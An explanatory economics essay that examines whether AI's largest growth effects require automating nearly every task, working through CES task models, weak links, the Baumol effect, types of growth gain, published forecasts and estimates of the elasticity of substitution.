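# Whether AI's largest growth effects require automating nearly every task

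## Tasks, weak links and the claim to be tested

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and electric light, the car, antibiotics and the personal computer all came into daily use without changing that rate for long. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) will be different is in dispute. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, a pace usually called explosive growth. Many economists expect far less, mainly because they think growth cannot take off until machines do almost all work, including research. Until then, they argue, the work left to people would hold everything else back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) says AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but argues that faster growth must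 wait until machines have taken over "the vast majority of the weak links".

If he is right, the largest economic gains may require AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, which many people also consider the most dangerous kind. Judging the argument requires a little economics, most of it in one formula.

### Output as a combination of tasks

A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, that a person or a machine can perform. Most jobs consist of several tasks. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) gives the example of a taxi driver, who drives the car, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car takes over the driving, and the driver may lose the job while still being able to do the other two tasks.

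Task models treat everything an economy makes as the joint result of many tasks. The standard formula, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use in a version with a continuous range of tasks, looks like this for a list of *n* tasks:

$$Y = Z\left(\alpha_1 X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_2 X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \dots + \alpha_n X_n^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

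Y is total output. Each X is how much of one task gets done, and each α is that task's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Z stands for general improvements, such as better quality, that raise output from any given mix of tasks. The most important symbol here is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists call the formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same however much of each task gets done.

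A second equation describes how each task gets done:

$$X_i = a_i K_i + b_i L_i$$

K is the capital (machines, software, AI systems) used on task *i*, and L is the labour. One unit of capital completes *a* units of the task, and one unit of labour completes *b*. Firms use whichever is cheaper per unit of the task. Suppose a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews a contract in half an hour, so a review costs $50. If a program costs $10 an hour and takes four hours per contract, a review costs $40, so the firm uses the program even though it is eight times slower. This switch from people to capital is automation. Automation is full when machines perform every task that production needs, and partial when they perform only some and people are still needed for the rest.

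Within a task, a person and a machine can replace each other completely, which is why the second equation adds them. The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The program may replace the lawyer at reviewing contracts without helping to meet the client, so evidence that AI can replace workers in particular tasks doesn't show that σ is high. σ also differs from the ease with which a whole economy swaps labour for capital, because more tasks switch to machines as wages rise, and σ doesn't include that switching.

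### What the value of σ decides

A simple example is a drug industry with two tasks of equal weight. Machines design drugs, and people test them on patients. The amount of each task starts at 1 and Z is also 1, so output is 1. The amount of design work then rises while testing stays at 1.

| Design work | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
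| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Rising without end | Approaches 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so ten units of design and one of testing give an output of 1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1), or 1.82. Going from ten units of design to a hundred adds only 0.16 more. While testing stays at one unit, output can never pass 2, however good the machines become. Economists call such tasks complements. Any σ below 1 gives a ceiling that is a fixed multiple of the amount of the task that has not grown, and the multiple depends on σ and the weights.

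At σ = 1, output in this example is the square root of the product of design and testing. There is still no output without testing, but if testing is held fixed above zero, every tenfold rise in design multiplies output by 3.16, without limit. Above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and the industry could produce without any testing. At σ = 2, one unit of design and no testing yields an output of 0.25.

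Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, explains the formula as a family of averages. As σ grows without limit, output becomes the ordinary average of the tasks. Output is the geometric average when σ is 1 and the harmonic average when σ is 0.5. As σ falls to zero, output becomes the smallest of the tasks.

The example makes the harsh assumption that the amount of testing is fixed. In a real economy, people whose design work is automated could move into testing and increase the amount done. This would raise the ceiling but not remove it, because the number of people is finite.

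### The Baumol effect and the weak link

In the same example, if each task earns what it adds to output, design and testing each start with half of the industry's income. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in design work cuts its income share to 9%, and a hundredfold rise cuts it to 1%. At that point, another 10% more design adds only about 0.1% to output, because design is plentiful and testing limits output.

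*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) describes what is now called the Baumol effect. It divides the economy into activities whose output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities whose output per hour can barely rise. Its extreme case is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of human labour at every performance. Wages in the two sectors have to move roughly together or the musicians would leave, so the cost of a concert rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner.

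The outcome depends on demand. If people spend a constant proportion of their money on each kind of output (the σ = 1 case), the slow sector's share of physical output falls towards zero. Baumol thought this was already happening to fine hand-worked furniture. But if people want both outputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0), workers must keep moving into the slow sector. In his model, growth then equals r/(1 + Ke^{rt}), where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time in years and K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. If r is 4% and the workforce is evenly split at the start, the economy initially grows by 2% a year. Fifty years later, 88% of workers are in the slow sector and growth is below 0.5%.

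Computing fits the pattern. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Software spending is about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

While Baumol was concerned with cost, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) brought into growth economics the idea that one bad component can ruin the whole. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Kremer gave every task a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that remains after the worker performs the task, and multiplied the qualities together. Ten tasks at 0.95 leave about 60% of the value, while ten at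 0.99 leave about 90%. Since no *q* can exceed 1, perfecting nine tasks cannot make up for a poor tenth. Adding workers of the same quality does not help either, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

In a 2011 journal paper, Jones carried this into the CES formula, which has an adjustable parameter for the strength of the effect. He wanted to explain why some countries are fifty times richer than others. Knowing how to make socks is of little use to a firm with erratic electricity and no spare parts for its knitting machines. In the sense adopted in the AI debate, a weak link is an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output, however much the other tasks improve.

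Automation entered growth theory mainly through Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which models inventions that save labour but need more capital. Firms adopt them only where wages are high enough to make the machines worth buying. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, restates the simplest version of the model with σ equal to 1. In that version, long-run growth is the rate of technical progress divided by the weight of the tasks that people still do. If progress runs at 1% a year, automating a third of the tasks gives growth of 1.5%, and automating two thirds gives 3%. There are no bottlenecks, and every step of automation raises long-run growth.

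Contrary to the model, growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly level throughout the twentieth century while machines kept taking over tasks. Aghion and colleagues fix this by setting σ below 1, so that tasks lose income share after machines take them over, a Baumol effect that offsets the spread of automation. Nakamura and Zeira instead add a steady supply of new tasks for people, which requires σ above 1, because otherwise firms would have no reason to adopt the new tasks. Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by keeping the list of tasks fixed. They count tilling the soil as one task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. The assumption that σ is below 1 is therefore tied to what counts as a task, so both are worth checking.

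### Where new ideas come from

Growth models include idea production because machines improve only when somebody improves them. The term means research and invention, treated as an activity with its own tasks and inputs. In many of these models, long-run growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and that productivity seems to be falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that maintaining the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much. They also found falling research productivity across other products, industries and firms.

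Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They find that patents per unit of research input have risen, and that the decline comes later, in how much firms grow once their patents are taken into account.

If ideas do get harder to find, steady growth needs an ever larger research effort, but a population can supply only so many researchers. AI could lift that limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, therefore distinguish automating production, which lets machines build more machines, from automating research, which lets machines design better ones. But research also consists of tasks, and some of them may be weak links. In Jones's example, computers invert matrices (a routine step in large calculations) at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis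 to test.

### Coverage and generality

"AI that can do everything" may refer to coverage or to generality. Coverage is the share of all tasks that AI systems can perform between them, while generality is the range of tasks that one system can perform. In an economy of 1,000 tasks, a thousand programs that each perform a different task give complete coverage with almost no generality. If the only AI is a single system that performs 600 tasks, that system is far more general than any of those programs, but it leaves 400 tasks to people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised system. Artificial general intelligence, which Trammell and Korinek define as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, would be close to fully general, but it would leave physical work uncovered until robots could do that work.

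In the growth formula, output depends on the share of tasks that capital performs, not on how many separate machines perform them. Any argument from growth to general AI therefore needs a further premise about how AI systems are built. The share of tasks AI can perform is only an upper bound on the share it does perform, because firms leave a task with people as long as people are cheaper.

### The chain of premises

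With these terms in place, the claim that the largest gains and the gravest dangers belong together comes out as a chain:

1. Tasks are complements: σ is below 1.
2. Growth is therefore limited for as long as any essential task stays with people.
3. The largest gains therefore need near-total coverage.
4. Near-total coverage needs AI that is general and has long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over days or months with little human direction.
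5. AI of that kind carries a risk of catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of it.
6. So the largest gains and the risk come together.

The links need different kinds of evidence. The first concerns a number that economists can try to estimate. The second and third are largely arithmetic once that number is given, although they also depend on how fast people improve at the tasks they keep. The fourth is about engineering and markets rather than growth theory, and the fifth belongs to research on AI safety. Someone can therefore accept all the economics but reject the conclusion at the fourth link, or agree that general AI is dangerous but deny that growth depends on it.

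The following sections test the links one at a time, starting with the phrase "the largest gains" in the third link. A one-time rise in output, a few decades of fast growth and growth that never stops accelerating may require different amounts of automation.

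## Decide whether the gain is a higher level, a burst or an explosion

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth give a percentage per year and leave out what happens afterwards, so it is often unclear which kind of gain they describe. An economy that grows by 20% a year for a decade and then slows down is very different from one that never slows, but both could be reported as "20% growth".

### Five kinds of gain

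Suppose an economy produces 1 unit of output today and would grow by 2% a year without AI. The table compares that path with five others.

| Path | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years | Growth rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 1.22 | 1.81 | 2% |
| Level gain of 10%, spread over ten years | 1.34 | 1.99 | 2% |
| Growth burst: 20% a year for ten years | 6.19 | 9.20 | 2% |
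| Lasting higher rate of 4% | 1.48 | 3.24 | 4% |
| Explosive growth of 30%, sustained | 13.8 | 2,620 | 30% |
| Growth singularity in year 50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 5%, and rising |

A level gain is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. If the rise is 10%, output stays 10% above the path without AI. A growth burst is a temporary period of fast growth while machines are taking over tasks. It also ends as a level gain, though possibly an enormous one. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, describes a decade of 20% growth as equivalent to about 90 years of ordinary progress. If growth then returned to its earlier rate, output would settle at about five times what it would have been.

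A lasting higher growth rate raises output less at first than a burst does. The economy growing at 4% takes 84 years to overtake the one that had the burst, but after that its lead grows every year. The 30% threshold for explosive growth sets a minimum growth rate but no duration, so a burst can be explosive for a few years and then stop.

In a growth singularity, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite at a finite date. The example in the table assumes that the growth rate is always 2% multiplied by the level of output, so that growth doubles whenever output doubles:

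$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 0.02\,Y^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y = \frac{1}{1-0.02t}$$

After 25 years output is 2 and growth is 4%. After 40 years output is 5 and growth is 10%, and ten years later output is infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the model must fail before that date, but the years leading up to it could still be realistic. The economy would also look unremarkable for a long time, because for the first 39 years it produces less than the one growing at a steady 4%.

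Whether a forecast describes a higher level, a burst or an explosion depends on how fast growth is at its peak and what happens to growth once machines have taken over all the tasks they ever will. It may fall back to its old rate, stay high or keep rising.

### Start from the level

Annual rates are hard to judge by intuition because small differences compound. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend asking first how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, the average annual rate is

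$$g = M^{1/T} - 1$$

For the economy to double in 15 years, it has to grow 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise in that time takes about 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling within the 15 years takes 6.1% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes almost 25%.

Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They say they are not making a forecast, and they accept that standard growth theory permits far higher rates, but they doubt that the five conditions required would all hold in practice. They note that Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

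Thinking in levels helps catch careless numbers, but it can't settle the dispute, because people judge what is plausible from their experience of slow growth, and the dispute is about whether slow growth will continue. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years multiplies income about twentyfold, which might have sounded just as absurd in the 1870s.

Moll has also bet money on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), two people stake $240,000 against $60,000 from three others, including the philosopher William MacAskill. The $60,000 side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll stakes $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Imas is not a party. At those odds, Moll's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20%, so taking it shows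 much less confidence than "extremely unlikely" suggests. The bet also doesn't test the 4 to 5% baseline, because Moll would still win if the American economy grew by 12% a year until 2033, even though his article would be wrong.

### Where the 30% threshold comes from

The bet calls 15% growth "explosive", which is half the usual threshold of 30%. That threshold became common through *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It defined explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. That is roughly ten times the present rate. World growth has risen tenfold twice before, taking thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and then only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Naively extending this pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades.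 Davidson weighed this against the long, steady 2% growth of income per person and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a definition that is stricter in one respect. World output must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It, reproduces a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that uses the same 130% test with a deadline of 2043, although a similar jump in world energy consumption would also count. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only one good year, and Moll's bet only one good quarter, so both would count a short burst as explosive growth.

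Theorists often use the term "explosive growth" differently. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the survey by Trammell and Korinek as covering explosive scenarios in which growth rates rise without bound or output approaches infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues likewise ask what can "prevent explosive growth" in a model where AI automates the production of ideas, without using a 30% threshold. Growth that rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year would accelerate forever, but would take 280 years to go from 2% to 30%. An economy that grew at 30% for five years and then stopped would meet the 30% definition without accelerating.

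The amount of automation a model requires also depends on the growth rate chosen as the threshold for a transformed economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with GATE, the group's model of AI development and the economy. With the default settings, annual growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks.

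### Sorting the forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts that range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Part of that range comes from listing different kinds of gain in one column.

At the low end is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a result ten times as large. The formula estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by multiplying four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets them side by side:

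| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Changing the inputs one at a time shows where the gap comes from. Acemoglu's numbers give 0.66%. With Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure, the result rises to 2.0%, and with their figure for profitable automation as well, it reaches 4.3%. The larger cost saving brings it to 6.4%, and the labour share supplies the rest. So the two papers disagree mostly about how much work AI will reach within ten years, and much less about how much it saves where it is used. (Acemoglu's working paper had a slightly higher ceiling of 0.71%.)

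Both results are level gains. People usually quote them as 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points of growth a year, but the Stone Center notes that such a rate applies only within the chosen period. To convert a gain in total factor productivity into a long-run gain in output per worker, Aghion and Bunel multiply by about 1.5, which would turn 6.8% into roughly 10%.

*Machines of Mind*, a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, distinguishes a higher level of output from faster growth. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and their work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%, which the essay spreads over ten years. In its "Level+Growth" scenario, faster innovation also adds one percentage point to annual growth indefinitely. From a baseline of 1.5% a year, output after 20 years is 1.59 times as large with the level gain alone and 1.93 times as large with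 both effects. After 60 years, it is 2.9 and 5.2 times as large. Cunningham's table records this scenario as +2.8% a year, apparently by adding the 1.8 points that last a decade to the one point that lasts indefinitely.

The predictions from people in the AI industry are harder to classify. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* for rates of "30%/year and beyond" in the decade ahead. As quoted, neither prediction covers what happens to growth later. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. The quoted words could equally describe two doublings over the whole decade, which would require growth of only about 15% a year.

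| Source | Claim | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% higher productivity after ten years | Level gain |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% higher productivity after ten years | Level gain |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 18% over ten years, plus one point a year | Level gain and a lasting higher rate |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% a year for 10 to 15 years, as a baseline | Burst or lasting higher rate |
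| Amodei | 10 to 15% a year | Burst or lasting higher rate, below the 30% threshold |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year and beyond | Explosive, for an unstated time |

### The usual mistake

The most common mistake is to answer a claim about one kind of gain with evidence about another. People often cite Acemoglu's estimate against predictions of explosive growth, but his formula adds up savings on a limited set of tasks over ten years. It doesn't include machines that build more machines or automated research, which produce explosive growth in the models where it occurs. His estimate could therefore be correct without showing that Aschenbrenner is wrong.

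According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That means output rose by about 1.1% in three months, and it would be the same kind of error to read this as the Moll and Imas baseline arriving early. The annual rate in the previous quarter was 2.2%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and that the upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment, including the construction of AI infrastructure. Such construction adds to output even if the AI it supports never automates any tasks.

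Productivity is a more relevant measure, and its growth has been less striking. The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is a quarterly increase expressed at an annual rate. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both rates are far below explosive growth, but they can't rule it out for the 2030s, because an economy on its way to a singularity may grow at ordinary rates for decades.

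The weak-links argument is open to the same confusion. In the drug industry described earlier, with σ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in automated design takes output from 1 to 1.98, just short of its ceiling. The ceiling rules out lasting growth from better design alone, but output still nearly doubles, and the growth rate on the way there depends entirely on how long the rise takes. Growth averages 4.7% a year if the rise takes 15 years and 14.6% if it takes five. If it took two years and seven months, the industry would grow at 30% a year before growth stopped, with people still doing half of its tasks.

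## Calculate the gain from automating only some tasks

In the drug industry described earlier, unlimited design work could at most double output, because people still did the testing. Jones and Tonetti calculate the same kind of limit for a whole economy from two numbers, σ and the share of national income that the automated tasks earn today.

### The ceiling when nothing else changes

Put the tasks that AI will take over in one group, A, and all the other tasks in a group R. Leaving out Z, which cancels, the output formula becomes

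$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_A X_A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_R X_R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

In a competitive market each group earns what it adds to output. The income share of group A, called *s*, is then A's term divided by the left-hand side:

$$s = \alpha_A\left(\frac{X_A}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Group R earns the other 1 − s.

Suppose machines now perform the tasks in A without limit, while the amount of everything in R stays the same. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so A's term falls to zero. R's term doesn't change, and it made up a fraction 1 − s of the original total. Therefore

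$$\left(\frac{Y_{new}}{Y_{old}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = 1-s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{Y_{new}}{Y_{old}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

For the drug industry, s is ½ and σ is 0.5, so the ceiling is again 2. Earlier versions of this result used the fraction of tasks that machines perform, which is hard to observe. This version uses income shares, which appear in the national accounts.

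Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software and to cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third, assuming that labour earns two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for cognitive work. The table adds a case in which the automated tasks account for 95% of income.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Income share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
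|---|---|---|---|---|
| What software does today | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour | 1/3 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Their paper reports 1.18 for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 1.19. By either figure, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour, which now earns a third of national income, would raise that income by less than a fifth.

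When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, this equals s, which is 2% for software, so Jones told an audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make people just 2% richer. At σ = 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain falls to 0.9%.

Assuming an infinite amount of cognitive work is less generous than it sounds. With σ at 0.3, doubling cognitive work raises output by 14%, about three quarters of the possible gain, and a tenfold increase achieves nearly all of it. At σ = 0.75, doubling raises output by 24%, while the maximum gain is 238%, so the quality of the AI continues to matter for much longer.

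The software figure is also limited to the tasks that software performs today. If AI could write any program for almost nothing, firms would use software for work that people do now, such as reviewing contracts, and s would have to include the income from that work. Two per cent is therefore the right share for estimating the gain from perfecting existing software, but it is too small for estimating the gain from automating programming.

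### When the freed workers move

Like the drug example, the formula keeps the amount of every other task fixed. That may be realistic for a few months, but over ten years most of the people whose work AI takes over would find other work.

Letting them move changes the result a good deal. The figures that follow are arithmetic on Jones and Tonetti's formula and do not appear in their paper. Suppose people do all the work, are equally productive at every task and earn the same wage. A group of tasks that earns a share s of income then employs a share s of the workers. If AI takes over those tasks and the workers spread out evenly over the rest, the amount of each remaining task rises by the factor 1/(1 − s). Output rises by that factor too, on top of the original gain:

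$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \times \frac{1}{1-s} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

For a third of income, this gives 1.78 at σ = 0.3 and 2.25 at σ = 0.5. The gain at σ = 0.3 is therefore about 78% instead of 19%.

The formula slightly overstates the gain in the cognitive-labour example, where a third of income goes to capital, because it assumes that displaced office workers can take over some of the machines' tasks. If capital stays fixed and does only its own tasks, the freed workers can move only into non-cognitive work, which doubles the labour there. The remaining terms are ⅓ for the machines' tasks and ⅓ × 2^((σ−1)/σ) for the people's tasks. At σ = 0.5 they add up to ⅓ + ⅙, or ½, so output doubles. At σ = 0.3 output rises by 48%.

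But capital wouldn't stay fixed for long, since a richer country invests more. If the capital stock eventually grows in proportion to output, the gain is larger than in any of the previous cases.

| What happens after AI takes over cognitive labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Workers move but are half as productive; capital fixed | 1.39 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
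| Workers move and are equally productive; capital fixed | 1.48 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Workers move and can also do the machines' tasks | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Workers move, and capital grows in line with output | 2.7 | 4.0 | 16 |

All of these are one-time gains with an upper limit. But spread over 20 years, a 19% gain would add less than one percentage point to annual growth, while a 2.7-fold rise would add about five.

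Letting workers move between tasks makes the most difference when AI automates almost everything. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which 5% of tasks can never be automated, and say that infinite automation of the other 95% multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use this formula in a discussion of the long run, although it assumes that workers stay on their original tasks. If everyone ended up working on the last 5% of tasks and did them equally well, each of those tasks would have 20 times as much labour, and output would rise 72-fold.

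Jones and Tonetti's own growth model includes this movement of workers. The version where people are equally productive at every task contains the term (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)), where β is the fraction of tasks that machines perform. They explain that concentrating labour on fewer tasks raises the amount of labour per task. In a footnote on how growth can accelerate, the same 1/(1 − σ) multiplies the automation rate, which is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3 the multiplier is 1.43, so the automation rate of 1.7% a year that they find for American private business adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to labour-augmenting productivity, the number by which the model multiplies the quantity of labour. The movement of workers therefore matters a great deal in their history and simulations, and the objection applies only to the simple examples.

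How far people can move between jobs is uncertain. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, models occupations as harder to substitute for each other the further apart their skills are. He finds that automation and AI tend to affect occupations with similar skills at the same time, so few people change jobs and the effect is mostly on wages. A bookkeeper whose job disappears would look for other office work, but AI may be taking that over too. Retraining as an electrician or a nurse takes years, and some people will never do it. Even so, if the freed workers are only half as productive in their new jobs, output rises by 39% at σ = 0.3, about twice the gain when nobody moves.

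The objection that displaced workers can move to other tasks differs from those that critics of the weak-links argument have mostly raised. It is more modest, because it accepts the whole weak-links model and changes only what people do after losing their old tasks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests several changes to the model, but none concerns where displaced workers go. The closest is to add "digital workers", a third input besides capital and labour, which grows through investment in AI. Digital workers would also help with bottleneck tasks, but only those that AI can do, whereas displaced people can help with the ones it can't. Coey also proposes that research would concentrate on the bottleneck tasks, and that people and machines may perform such tasks together, so that better machines make the people faster. Bayesian Investor expects faster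 growth than Jones mainly because automation comes sooner.

### What the estimates of σ measure

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 lifts the smallest gain from automating cognitive labour from 19% to 238%. Economists have produced thousands of estimates relevant to σ, but most measure a slightly different quantity.

Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3, based on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which measures how strongly firms shift from one to the other when their relative cost changes. These estimates are upper bounds on σ because this elasticity also includes switching whole tasks to machines, which σ leaves out. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review by Gechert and colleagues as supporting a mean of 0.3, and other estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

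In *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, Young (2025) interprets the same review differently. The review covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, and three quarters of the estimates are below 1. Young reports that correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour striking results) brings the figure to about 0.5. His own estimate, from 61 American industries between 1987 and 2021, is also around 0.5. That is compatible with a σ of 0.3 but doesn't establish it.

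All such estimates depend on strong assumptions, because the same data can fit very different elasticities. In Young's data, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages rose by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. If technical progress made capital and labour more productive at the same rate, the elasticity is about 1.9, because capital per unit of labour grew almost twice as fast as relative wages. But if progress raised labour's productivity 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, the elasticity is 0.5. To choose between such explanations, Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic", but his main conclusions hold when he relaxes it.

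An elasticity of 0.5, or any other value below 1, also implies, oddly, that capital became less productive over those years, even though computers improved enormously. Young calculates that the elasticity would have to be above 1.38 for the productivity of both capital and labour to have risen. The task model offers an explanation. As machines take over more tasks, the economy spreads its capital more thinly, and measured productivity per unit of capital falls. This explanation is respectable, but it means the case for a low elasticity relies partly on the task model being right.

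Studies of occupations come closer to measuring substitution between tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) assume a value of 0.5 for substitution between tasks within an industry and 0.3 for substitution between the products of different sectors. The 0.5 comes from Anders Humlum's research on robots in Danish manufacturing, which concerns how easily factories can replace work in one occupation with work in another. Ariel Burstein and his co-authors estimate a value above 1 for substitution between occupations across the American economy. Some of the difference may come from what the studies cover. A factory with too few welders has limited options, but a whole economy can also make fewer of the things that need welding. Occupations are also bundles of tasks, so two occupations that share many tasks can replace each other more easily than individual tasks can.

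Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, finds that robots replace production workers more easily than capital goods in general do. A 10% fall in the cost of using robots is associated with a 1.2% fall in wages in American production and transport occupations. But this is substitution within a task, so it isn't evidence that σ is high.

Computing offers a simpler check on whether σ is below 1. If it is, computing's share of income should fall as computing becomes abundant, as design's share did in the drug industry. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. They say this is what we should expect if σ is below 1.

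The falling share fits a σ below 1, but the fall looks too small for a σ as low as 0.3. A cautious guess is that the amount of computing per unit of output has risen a hundredfold since 2000. If computers still did the same tasks as in 2000, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their income share from 4.3% to about a ten-thousandth of 1%, while a fall to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.93. Computers have probably taken over many new tasks since then, each bringing some income with it, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. That could reconcile a low σ with the small fall, but the share would then reflect two opposing forces, so we can't use it to work out how far below 1 σ is.

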